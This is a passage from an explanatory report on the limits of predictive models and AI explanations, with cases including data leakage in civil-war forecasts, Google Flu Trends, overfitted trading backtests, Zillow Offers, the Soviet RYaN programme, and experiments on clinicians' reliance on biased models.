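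A single training run can include a great many comparisons that the analyst may not notice. A program that builds decision trees, for example, compares the available inputs at each step and keeps the most useful one.

### Civil-war forecasts that had seen the answers

Political scientists used to study civil wars mainly with logistic regression. From 2016, several papers claimed that more complex models predicted these wars far better. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, searched the literature and found 12 papers that forecast civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared their complete code and data. They found errors in exactly the four papers that claimed complex models were superior, all of which had been published in leading journals.

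The most striking result came from Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), whose random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.94 on test data supposedly kept out of training. But more than 95 per cent of the values in that test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. A program had filled the gaps using patterns in the training data, and its input also included the outcomes in the test set.

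Filling in missing values this way leaks the answer. Suppose agricultural exports average 20 per cent of national income in countries where war breaks out and 10 per cent elsewhere. If the figure for a country that went to war is missing, the program fills in a value close to 20 per cent. The random forest then uses that value to "predict" war.

The random forest ranked agricultural exports highest of all its variables. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), the preprint of Kapoor and Narayanan's paper, compares the recorded values of this variable with the ones the program had filled in. The recorded values for war and peace overlapped considerably, but the filled-in values did not overlap at all. A chart showing that the model relied on agricultural exports would have been correct, and it would have looked sensible because it is easy to think of reasons why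 dependence on farming might lead to conflict.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused the filled-in dataset, so their models had the same advantage. The preprint gives these AUCs before and after correction.

| Paper | Best complex model, reported | Best complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
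| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The corrected figures in the first row show that the evidence for the random forest's superiority came from the leak. The complex models in these papers gained more from the leak because they could learn that peaceful countries had values within a narrow band, while logistic regression can only learn that risk rises or falls with a variable. The corrected figures are not good estimates of how predictable civil war is, since they still come from a test set with almost nothing in it.

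The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues (2019), had a cruder problem, because its inputs included columns that recorded whether a civil war had started or was in progress. Its best models were right 99.0 per cent of the time, but after Kapoor and Narayanan removed those columns and made other corrections, the best complex models were right 97.4 per cent of the time. Simply predicting that each country would stay at war or at peace, as it had been the year before, was right 97.5 per cent of the time.

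An explanation might have exposed this last error, because anyone who saw "civil wars in progress" among the inputs to a civil-war forecast would question it. It would not have exposed the errors in the other three papers, where the variables were legitimate but a program had filled in missing values incorrectly. Two published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues' paper missed this error, and the code that Muchlinski's team released in reply still contained it. Kapoor and Narayanan found it by going through the code and data.

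#### How widespread leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reports of leakage from other disciplines. They found 22 papers that documented leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. They keep a running list on a Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which covered 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024.

These totals do not measure how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found problems. Even among those reviews, the proportion of papers with faults varies widely. One review of models that predict court decisions found faults in 156 of 171 papers, and one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless consider their total a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. In cancer research, *Bridging Discovery and Treatment* describes leakage as a recurring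 problem in models that search for biological markers of disease, but notes that most demonstrations of it come from research on methods, not from trials of the markers.

The list sorts leakage into eight types, which fall into three groups. In the first group, studies did not properly separate the training and test data, as when duplicate records put the same case in both. In the second, studies used an input that nobody would have at the time of prediction, such as whether a patient takes blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. In the third, the test cases did not represent the cases the claim was about. For example, a study of autism diagnosis left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose.

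Leakage can also occur when language models are tested on past events. If a model's training text includes news reports about how a crisis ended, the model may "forecast" that crisis by reproducing the reported outcome, while giving reasons that read like analysis. A test avoids this problem only if the events happened after the model's training text ends and nothing else in the test reveals the result.

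### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends had a better test than the civil-war papers and still failed. It was a public service that estimated how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness, one to two weeks before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). To build it, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and checked how well each one, by itself, tracked the CDC's weekly figures in nine regions (*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, 2009). This required 450 million small models, each fitted to only 128 weeks of data.

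The program ranked the searches and then tried combining different numbers of them. The best fit came from the top 45, all of which were related to flu or similar illnesses. But 19 of the next 55 had nothing to do with flu. Searches for "high school basketball" made the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. Accuracy dropped steeply when the program added the 81st search, "oscar nominations".

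The final model used a single input, the share of all searches that belonged to the chosen 45:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q) + ε

Here P is the proportion of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the proportion of searches, logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P), and ε is the error. Ginsberg and colleagues tested the model on 42 later weeks that they had kept out of every earlier step. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

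That result was less informative than it looks. The 42 weeks covered little more than one flu season, and each week's flu level is close to the previous week's, so they amounted to far fewer than 42 independent tests. The season was also ordinary, so searches that rose and fell with winter would have passed almost as easily as searches that followed the flu.

Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which spread outside the usual season. Google updated the model that year, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates reached more than double the official figures.

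Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that worried but healthy people might search for flu and inflate the estimates. Press coverage may have had this effect in the winter of 2012–13, but it can hardly explain errors that lasted two years. Google's changes to its search engine are a more likely cause. Google reported in 2011 that it had started to suggest related searches, and in 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could lead people with a cold to search for flu. Searches about flu treatments, and about how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is indirect because Google never published the model's 45 searches, so outsiders could not rebuild it.

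A list of those searches would probably have reassured most users, since they were all about illness, but it would not have shown that the relationship between searching and being ill was changing. Comparison with a simpler forecast did show how little the model added. The simpler forecast, based on the season and on CDC figures that were already available, had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, who had published an analysis of the failure earlier that year, stress in *Twitter* (2014) that the problems with Google Flu Trends are not inherent to research with big data.

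### Why the best trading rule disappoints

Investors often judge a trading rule by a backtest, which calculates how much money the rule would have made in the past. Testing another rule takes almost no effort, so an analyst can test thousands and present the one with the best result. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2013) calculates how good that result will look if none of the rules works.

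They measure success with the Sharpe ratio, which is a rule's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. A worthless rule has a true ratio of 0, but its measured ratio over one year varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. If an analyst tests N independent worthless rules on y years of data, the best of them will on average have a measured ratio of about

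[(1 − γ) · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))] / √y

where γ ≈ 0.577, e ≈ 2.718 and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Ten rules and one year of data give 1.57. With five years of data, 45 rules are enough for an expected ratio of 1. The winner's expected ratio in later years is still 0. A rule with some real merit also tends to do worse after its selection, because the analyst picked it partly for its luck.

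Bailey and colleagues searched 1,000 days of random prices for the best monthly trading rule. They tried 8,800 combinations of the day of purchase or sale, the holding period and the loss at which to give up. The best rule bought on the 11th business day of each month and sold four days later. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test gave a probability of less than 1 per cent that its true ratio was below zero. The rule is simple enough for anyone to read, but explaining it would not show whether it works.

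They also argue that a good backtest can be a sign of future losses. One of their simulations forces every rule to have the same total return over the whole period, so a rule that does well in the first half must do badly in the second. This result follows from the constraint, so it is little evidence about markets. In another simulation, a rule's gains tend to reverse over time, so strong early performance is again followed by weak performance. This is more plausible, but it applies to a particular rule only to the extent that the rule's returns actually reverse.

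In a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks had developed and promoted, performance fell by a median of 73 per cent between the backtest and actual use (quoted in Alpha Architect, 2018). Overfitting is probably part of the reason, but markets also change, and other investors may copy a strategy until it stops working.

An investor can correct for the search by comparing the winner with the best result that chance would produce. By the formula above, the best of 100 independent worthless rules would achieve a ratio of about 1.27 over four years. Bailey's team had tried 8,800 rules, many of them nearly identical, so the result was unremarkable. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) developed a fuller version of this correction that also allows for non-normal returns.

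The correction depends on knowing how many rules the analyst tried, and Bailey and colleagues say that analysts almost never report this number. They compare this omission to an old fraud in which a swindler writes to 10,240 people, telling half that the stock market will rise and half that it will fall. Each month he repeats this with only those who received the correct forecast. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to hand over their savings.

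### Safeguards when there are few precedents

The usual defences against chance findings are correcting for the number of tests, committing to an analysis in advance and holding back some data for a final test. All three work well for a company analysing thousands of customers but are much weaker for a retailer analysing 20 crises or 40 market entries.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent limit by the number of tests. It would reject the wedding indicator, because with 1,000 tests a correlation has to exceed 0.78 to pass. But it would also reject most real indicators. The table shows the effect on an indicator whose true correlation with the fall in sales is 0.6, which is strong for economics. The last column is approximate and assumes normally distributed data.

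| Indicators tested on 20 crises | Correlation needed to pass | Chance that the real indicator passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 8% |

With only 20 crises, no correction can make a search through 1,000 indicators productive. An unrelated indicator would usually fit the crises better by chance than the real one. The retailer does much better by choosing one to five indicators for reasons independent of these crises, such as evidence from household surveys.

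Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis and method before they see the results, so nobody can quietly replace a failed indicator with a successful one. This works best for events that have not happened yet. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later. Preregistering a study of past crises is less convincing, because an economist who remembers the crash of 2008 will tend to choose indicators that would have predicted it. Before entering a market, a board can record what it expects to happen, but it may have to wait five years for the result and will then have only one new case.

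Holding back data has a similar weakness. If the analyst sets aside 5 of the 20 crises, a correlation in those five must exceed 0.88 to pass the 5 per cent test, so even the real indicator would usually fail. Of the 50 indicators that passed by chance on the other 15 crises, about one would pass again on these five, in the same direction. Kapoor and Narayanan give a real example of how little a small test set can establish. A civil-war model by Blair and Sambanis had an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95. Testing many models on the same held-back cases makes the problem worse, because the analyst is then searching those cases too.

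The shuffling test suggested earlier for SHAP charts works with any number of cases if the analyst repeats the whole search on the shuffled outcomes. If the best indicator in the shuffled data also has a correlation of about 0.68, the original result means little. The test will still understate the problem if colleagues have already tried and discarded other indicators.

Checking for leakage does not require many cases either. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form in which researchers justify how they separated training from test data, why each input is legitimate and whether the test cases match the claim. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines later agreed on a 32-question checklist, *REFORMS* (2023), which covers the conduct and reporting of such studies more broadly. People can fill in either one wrongly, and outsiders need the code and data to verify the answers. The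 retailer's small dataset helps here, because an analyst can trace every figure for the forty market entries to its source by hand and check that it was available before the stores opened.

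## The record of predictive systems in business and military strategy

Acting on a pattern may change it, so an analyst who has traced every figure to its source and ruled out chance can still get the next decision wrong. Companies and governments have built systems to guide such decisions, and a few of these systems have enough of a public record to examine.

### How acting on a forecast can change the outcome

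In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. The usual example of this "Lucas critique" is that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Unexpected inflation can lead employers to hire more people, because prices rise faster than agreed wages. But if a government raises inflation on purpose, workers come to expect it and demand higher wages in advance, so the gain in employment disappears.

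This problem differs from confounding. In the earlier example, opening stores never affected revenue, whereas unexpected inflation did affect employment. Even an estimate from a perfect experiment would have stopped being true once people expected the policy.

Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that changes what it forecasts. Suppose a company buys homes in a town where prices would otherwise rise by 4 per cent a year. It buys more when it expects faster growth, and each percentage point in its forecast, f, adds half a point to actual growth, g:

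g = 4 + 0.5f

The company first forecasts that prices will rise by 4 per cent, but they rise by 6. It retrains its model and forecasts 6 per cent, and prices rise by 7. If it keeps retraining, the forecast and the outcome converge at 8 per cent. The model is then perfectly accurate, but half of the growth comes from the company's own purchases and would vanish if it stopped buying. A SHAP chart might attribute the forecast to recent sale prices. That would describe the model accurately but would not show that the company had pushed those prices up.

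In 2020, Juan Perdomo and three co-authors introduced the term "performatively stable" for a model that is best for the data its own use produces. Another model might still lead to better results.

Forecasting is harder when an opponent may try to make the forecast fail. An army that knows its enemy is counting trucks can move its loaded trucks at night and drive empty ones around by day.

### Zillow Offers

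In 2018, Zillow, a US property website, started Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold homes. To decide how much to pay, the company had to estimate each home's later sale price, so an overestimate could lead it to overpay. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, it had to forecast prices at least six months ahead.

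In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November, it announced that it would close its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax.

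Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not bought yet. These were presumably homes it had already agreed to buy, since *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (National Mortgage Professional, 2021) reports that it had stopped signing new contracts.

The $304 million overpayment averages about $31,000 across all the homes Zillow bought that quarter, or roughly 8 per cent of the average $387,000 it received for the homes it sold. That might be tolerable on one house, but Zillow had made the same kind of error on thousands at once.

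#### What the company blamed

*Zillow to stop home-flipping amid pricing 'unpredictability'* (Associated Press, 2021) reports that when Zillow paused its home purchases in October, it blamed a renovation backlog caused by shortages of labour and supplies. Within two weeks, it closed the business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, instead cited the unpredictability of home prices, which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated". He added that expanding further would make the company's earnings and balance sheet too volatile, and that the service reached only a small portion of its customers.

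Both explanations may be true. In its November results, the company still attributed the division's disappointing revenue to limited capacity for renovation and resale. The two problems could also have made each other worse, because a three-month wait for a builder means the company has to forecast a home's price three months further ahead.

When Zillow announced the closure of Zillow Offers, chief executive Rich Barton blamed the unpredictability of home prices, which would be a problem for any human or machine forecaster. The announcement does not describe the model or its inputs, or how often employees overrode the model. It also does not confirm the explanations given in later commentary, which often blames a faulty algorithm. Some commentators add that managers raised offers to grow faster, or that sellers knew more about their homes than the company did, and the announcement does not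 confirm these claims either.

Sellers' choices can lead a company to overpay for homes even when its model is good. Suppose the model overvalues as many homes as it undervalues, so that its errors average zero. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so the company ends up owning mostly overvalued homes. Testing the model on all recent sales would not reveal this, because the bias appears only among the homes whose owners accept. Zillow's announcement does not show how much of the loss came from this effect.

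#### Whether an explanation would have helped

A feature attribution chart for one of these homes would probably have listed its size, its location and recent sales nearby, all sensible reasons for a valuation. The chart would not have shown that builders were running late, that owners were rejecting the low offers, or that the market might slow before the home was ready to sell. Comparing actual resale prices with the forecasts every week could have revealed a problem, though only after the first homes had sold.

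Zillow had far more data than a retailer with forty past market entries, and it received feedback within months. But it planned to resell the homes it bought that summer into the same national market at about the same time. The 9,680 purchases were so closely linked that they were closer to one case than to thousands for predicting how the business would cope with a change in the market. Together, these operational decisions amounted to a strategic one that the company could not quickly reverse.

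### RYaN and the search for signs of nuclear war

In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence tried to forecast a surprise nuclear attack by the United States, an event that had never happened. The programme was called RYaN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf* describes it as the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history.

RYaN had two parts: a computer model that compared Soviet and American power, and a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing to attack. Neither was machine learning in the modern sense. As far as the declassified record shows, experts chose what to measure and what to look for. A program could not have learned from earlier American nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union, because there had been none.

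#### What the computer model calculated

The main public source on the model is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report, now partly declassified. It relies on secret sources and presents several details about the model only as reported.

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s. Later in the decade, the agency reportedly told Soviet leaders that it could not assess the balance of power without such a model, and they approved it. About 200 employees entered new data, including classified figures on the Soviet budget, workforce and currency reserves. The program used more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. It combined them into a single score for Soviet power, on a scale where American power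 was always 100.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model calculated in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and military leaders would warn the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The report also mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of such a drop, but censors have removed the words that introduce this claim, so readers cannot tell how reliable it is. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found no evidence that Soviet leaders had planned anything based on the score, and could not establish how much the score influenced them.

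The score measured Soviet strength relative to that of the United States, but Soviet leaders needed to know whether the United States would attack. The KGB's analysts connected the two by assuming that the Americans might strike if they gained decisive superiority. A breakdown of the Soviet score of 45 could have shown exactly how many points the country had lost because of its economy or its technology. Even if the breakdown matched the calculation exactly, it would not have been evidence that a lower score made an attack more likely.

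The choice of factors was also questionable, because they reportedly came from what Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War, which ended before either side had nuclear missiles. The board suspected that the model still appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers and it seemed to turn a confusing situation into a number.

#### What the agents looked for

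In May 1981, the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told a conference of its senior officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB then ordered its officers abroad to look for evidence. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) describes instructions sent to London in February 1983 to check how much blood was in blood banks and to watch the heads of churches and banks.

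By the mid-1980s, the list had grown to 292 indicators, covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) includes these:

- many official cars in the White House car park;
- former presidents arriving in Washington;
- several officials leaving a reception or a ball unexpectedly at the same time;
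- an increase in anti-Soviet propaganda.

Some of these signs might well appear before a nuclear attack, but they also appear at other times. Suppose the White House car park fills up in 90 per cent of weeks before an attack and in 10 per cent of ordinary weeks. If the chance of an attack in a given week is 1 in 10,000, a full car park raises it to only about 9 in 10,000. The officers needed to know how often each sign occurred in peacetime, which a list of signs does not include.

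Many signs together are not much better evidence than one, because an ordinary crisis or a military exercise can produce dozens at once. In November 1983, the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Schaefer and colleagues point out that the exercise would have matched several entries in the later catalogue. Aircraft had flown 16,000 American troops to Europe for the wider series of exercises, staff put on protective clothing, and commanders practised a new format for messages about nuclear weapons.

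#### How assumptions shaped the evidence

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, described RYaN as a vicious circle. Officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more. This resembles performative prediction, except that the forecast changed the reports rather than the event.

Assumptions also affected which signs the KGB chose. Schaefer and colleagues note that some signs reflected how the Soviet Union and its allies would have prepared for war, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering large numbers of cattle. The Soviet and East German services even treated reassuring information as a warning. Their agents inside NATO headquarters had learned that NATO's crisis procedures were meant to detect an attack by the East in time to defend against it, but the services concluded that NATO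 could also use these procedures to launch an attack.

Andropov's views were more complicated than his speech suggests. According to the historian Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Andropov told the head of East German intelligence and security in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought the Americans wanted enough military superiority to win without fighting.

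Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The advisory board believed that Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American attack, and noted that Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert during Able Archer. Miles argues that the leaders never considered a pre-emptive strike and that RYaN was still little more than a research project in 1983. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) support Gordievsky's description of the search for signs of an attack and show that concern about war reached the highest levels of the Soviet leadership.

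These accounts are partly compatible, since leaders can fear a war without having a working system to predict one. The East German files suggest that the system worked poorly. The two intelligence services struggled to decide which indicators mattered most, apparently never ranked or weighted them, and had unresolved problems with their software. In 1986, East German intelligence reported that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators "to varying degrees", but the files contain no explanation of what that meant.

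Explaining RYaN's indicator system would have added little, because anyone in the programme could already read the list of indicators. They lacked a record of how often each sign occurred in ordinary times and whether the officers reporting it believed it meant anything. Historians have not found the RYaN report for November 1983, so nobody can say how Moscow interpreted the signs during Able Archer. A KGB report for May 1988 concluded that Western activity was essentially ordinary, so the programme did not always raise an alarm.

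#### The same mistake in Washington

American analysts also relied too heavily on one interpretation. In two 1984 estimates, they stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The advisory board later concluded that the evidence had not justified their confidence and that the analysts had explained away facts that did not fit.

The board recommended describing several possible interpretations and rating each on how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The Soviet statements might have been propaganda, a product of a power struggle in Moscow or an expression of real fear. Even someone who considered real fear the least likely could see that ignoring it was the most dangerous mistake, because a provocative exercise might then start a war. This method is useful when the evidence cannot settle which interpretation is correct.

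### Raven Sentry and newer military systems

Raven Sentry, an American system for predicting insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, has a better reputation. Thomas Spahr, an army colonel who had served on the intelligence staff there, described it in 2024 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. The system looked for conditions that had preceded earlier attacks, using mostly unclassified information such as the weather, the calendar, news reports, social media and commercial satellite images.

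According to Spahr, the system's predictions were about 70 per cent accurate by October 2020. Analysts were supposed to treat a warning as a reason to look more closely, not as a conclusion. The American withdrawal in 2021 ended the project.

Such a system is likely to do better than RYaN. Insurgents attacked often, so it had many past cases to learn from, and its users found out within days or weeks whether a prediction had come true. A false alarm also does little harm if it only prompts an analyst to examine some images.

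Even so, a figure of 70 per cent is hard to interpret by itself. If it means that 70 per cent of warnings preceded an attack, it does not show how many attacks the system missed. A fair test would also compare the system with a simple rule, such as expecting attacks wherever one occurred the month before. The figure comes from someone close to the project, and outsiders do not have the data to check it.

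The warnings may also have changed the results. If soldiers reinforced a town after a warning and no attack followed, the warning might have been wrong or the reinforcements might have deterred the insurgents. Counting a deterred attack as a false alarm would make the system look worse than it was. Insurgents who realised that the Americans expected attacks in certain conditions could also have attacked in different ones, and the project ended too soon to show how well the system would have predicted those attacks.

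An explanation could have helped the analysts. If it showed that a warning rested mainly on an approaching holiday, they could have checked whether anything else pointed to an attack. The explanation would not have revealed a local truce or a change of insurgent commander unless the data contained some trace of it.

Newer military systems are not clearly better documented. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes several that process intelligence or suggest targets, but much of the public information about them comes from company marketing or journalists' interviews. Secrecy makes it hard to establish how accurate these systems are or how much their users rely on them.

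Lavender, an Israeli system, estimates how likely individual people are to pose a threat. Its inputs include phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address. Moving often might help to identify fighters in peacetime, but it is much weaker evidence once bombing has forced large numbers of civilians from their homes. This could be a clear case of a decision changing the pattern on which it was based. Wood and colleagues do not report how the system deals with this. If a feature attribution showed the change of address, an analyst with time to investigate might ask why the person had moved.

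### Stating a theory and testing it

All these systems left important causal assumptions outside the calculation. *Structural Causal Models in Strategy* (2023), a conference abstract, recommends that managers use structural causal models, which state such assumptions in the kind of equations on which Karimi would base explanations. It argues that these models could make AI more explainable and robust when companies use it for strategy, but it reports no test of whether companies that use them make better decisions.

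A causal model of Zillow Offers would have had to include sellers' decisions and renovation times as well as home values. The chance that an owner accepts an offer depends on how it compares with what the owner thinks the home is worth. The number of homes the company buys affects how long renovations take, which affects when it can sell and therefore at what price. Drawing these connections would have raised questions about sellers and builders that a chart of a home's features leaves out, although the right connections are much easier to identify after a business has failed.

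The people who built the RYaN model knew they were assuming that Soviet weakness would invite an American attack. That assumption was a causal theory, but writing it down was not enough, because they had no safe way to test it.

Arnaldo Camuffo and three co-authors tested whether people make better decisions when they learn to test their theories. In a randomised trial published in 2020, they gave 116 Italian start-ups ten training sessions on developing a business idea and getting market feedback. They taught a random half to work like scientists, by stating why their idea should succeed, deriving predictions from that theory and testing them rigorously. The other founders covered the same general subjects but decided for themselves how to assess their ideas.

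Over about a year, the founders with scientific training performed better on average and were more likely to switch to a different idea. Camuffo and his co-authors think the training helped them recognise bad ideas that looked promising and good ideas that did not. In a later study combining four trials with 759 firms, Camuffo and a larger team found that trained founders were more likely to abandon an idea and tended to make a few major changes rather than none or many.

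The founder-training trials are stronger evidence than any of the historical cases, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained founders were already more capable. However, the trials did not test AI explanations, and they cannot separate the benefit of having a theory from the benefit of testing it, since the training covered both.

The results are harder to apply to a board. A founder can interview twenty customers in a week and drop the idea after spending little, whereas a retailer learns whether its stores are profitable only after signing leases and hiring staff. But the retailer can test some parts of its theory more cheaply. Before committing, it could ask a sample of its online customers in the new country whether they would visit a store, and find out how many of the orders came from households. It could also decide in advance which answers would make it stay out.

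## Experiments and surveys on how people use explanations

Researchers have tested AI explanations on clinicians, property experts and paid volunteers. In a typical experiment, everyone receives a model's advice, and a randomly chosen group also sees an explanation of it.

### Understanding, reliance and better decisions

An explanation might help people understand a model, judge when to rely on it, or make better decisions, and it can do any one of these without the others.

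Researchers often test understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do in a new case. To test reliance, they include some wrong advice. Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. They usually measure decision quality by the share of final answers that are right.

Two doctors can score equally well with a model's advice even if only one of them catches any of its errors. Suppose the model gives yes-or-no advice that is right in 80 of 100 cases. The first doctor always follows it and gets 80 cases right. The second overrules 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations but also 10 of the 80 correct ones, so she gets 80 right too. The hospital then uses the model on a new group of patients, for whom it is right only 60 per cent of the time. The first doctor's score falls to 60. If the second doctor still overrules half of the wrong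 recommendations and one in eight of the correct ones, she averages 72.5.

Asking people how much they trust a model does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that one person may trust a system because it agrees with them, while another may have to rely on a system they distrust.

### The trial with 457 clinicians

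A randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and co-authors, published in JAMA in 2023, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

According to Physician's Weekly, each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's advice. Three of those six predictions came from a normal model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians also received explanations and 231 did not.

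The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-ray. For the biased models, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians were about 73 per cent accurate without AI. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's advice added to or subtracted from that accuracy.

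| | Advice only | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Accuracy fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw biased advice with explanations, and by about two points more when they saw it without them. The harm therefore came from the biased advice. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the heat maps reduced the harm, though it cannot rule out a modest benefit. Clinicians made many more mistakes even when the evidence of bias was on the screen.

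With heat maps, advice from the normal model added 4.4 points and advice from the biased model subtracted 9.1. Clinicians would therefore benefit on average only if more than about two-thirds of the advice came from the normal model.

Jabbour explained that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. They would have to infer from a bright patch over a bone that the model is estimating the patient's age, and diagnose the patient at the same time. A written note that the model relied on age might have worked better, but the trial did not test one. Comparing the model's errors across age groups before anyone used it would probably have exposed the bias more reliably than asking each clinician to spot it.

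### The cost of checking advice

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether explanations make people more likely to follow wrong advice.

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and co-authors asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

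In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and co-authors reported five experiments in which a total of 731 people had to find the correct way out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit, and in some versions it also marked the route. In difficult mazes, the marked route reduced over-reliance on the AI, because solving such a maze takes a long time but checking whether a marked route goes through a wall is easy. The benefit disappeared when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to check.

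Vasconcelos and her co-authors explain the pattern by weighing the costs and benefits of checking. A simple version of their idea is that checking is worthwhile when

c < p · d · L,

where c is the cost of checking, p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, and L is the loss from following wrong advice. Suppose a wrong answer costs a participant 50 cents and the advice is wrong 20 per cent of the time. A check that catches 90 per cent of errors is worth 9 cents (0.2 × 0.9 × 50). That justifies a few seconds of effort but perhaps not two minutes. If the check catches only 10 per cent of errors, it is worth 1 cent.

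A marked route makes checking easy and effective. The reasons given for an answer to a law-school question may be almost as hard to check as the question is to answer, and they can make a wrong answer sound convincing. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the two sets of results, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

When a retailer's board reads a SHAP chart as a list of causes, p and L may both be large, but d is very small. The chart, unlike the route through a maze, does not contain the evidence that would expose the error.

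People may also not read an explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted which university students would drop out. The 283 people in the analysis made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. In one round, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of those tested missed it. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 44.8 per cent of cases.

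Participants' accuracy still rose from 65.5 per cent before the AI's suggestion to 72.3 per cent after it. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases, or 73 per cent, so participants would have done about as well by copying it every time. The hidden instruction was also a harsh test of attention, because it came in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice and they had little reason to read further.

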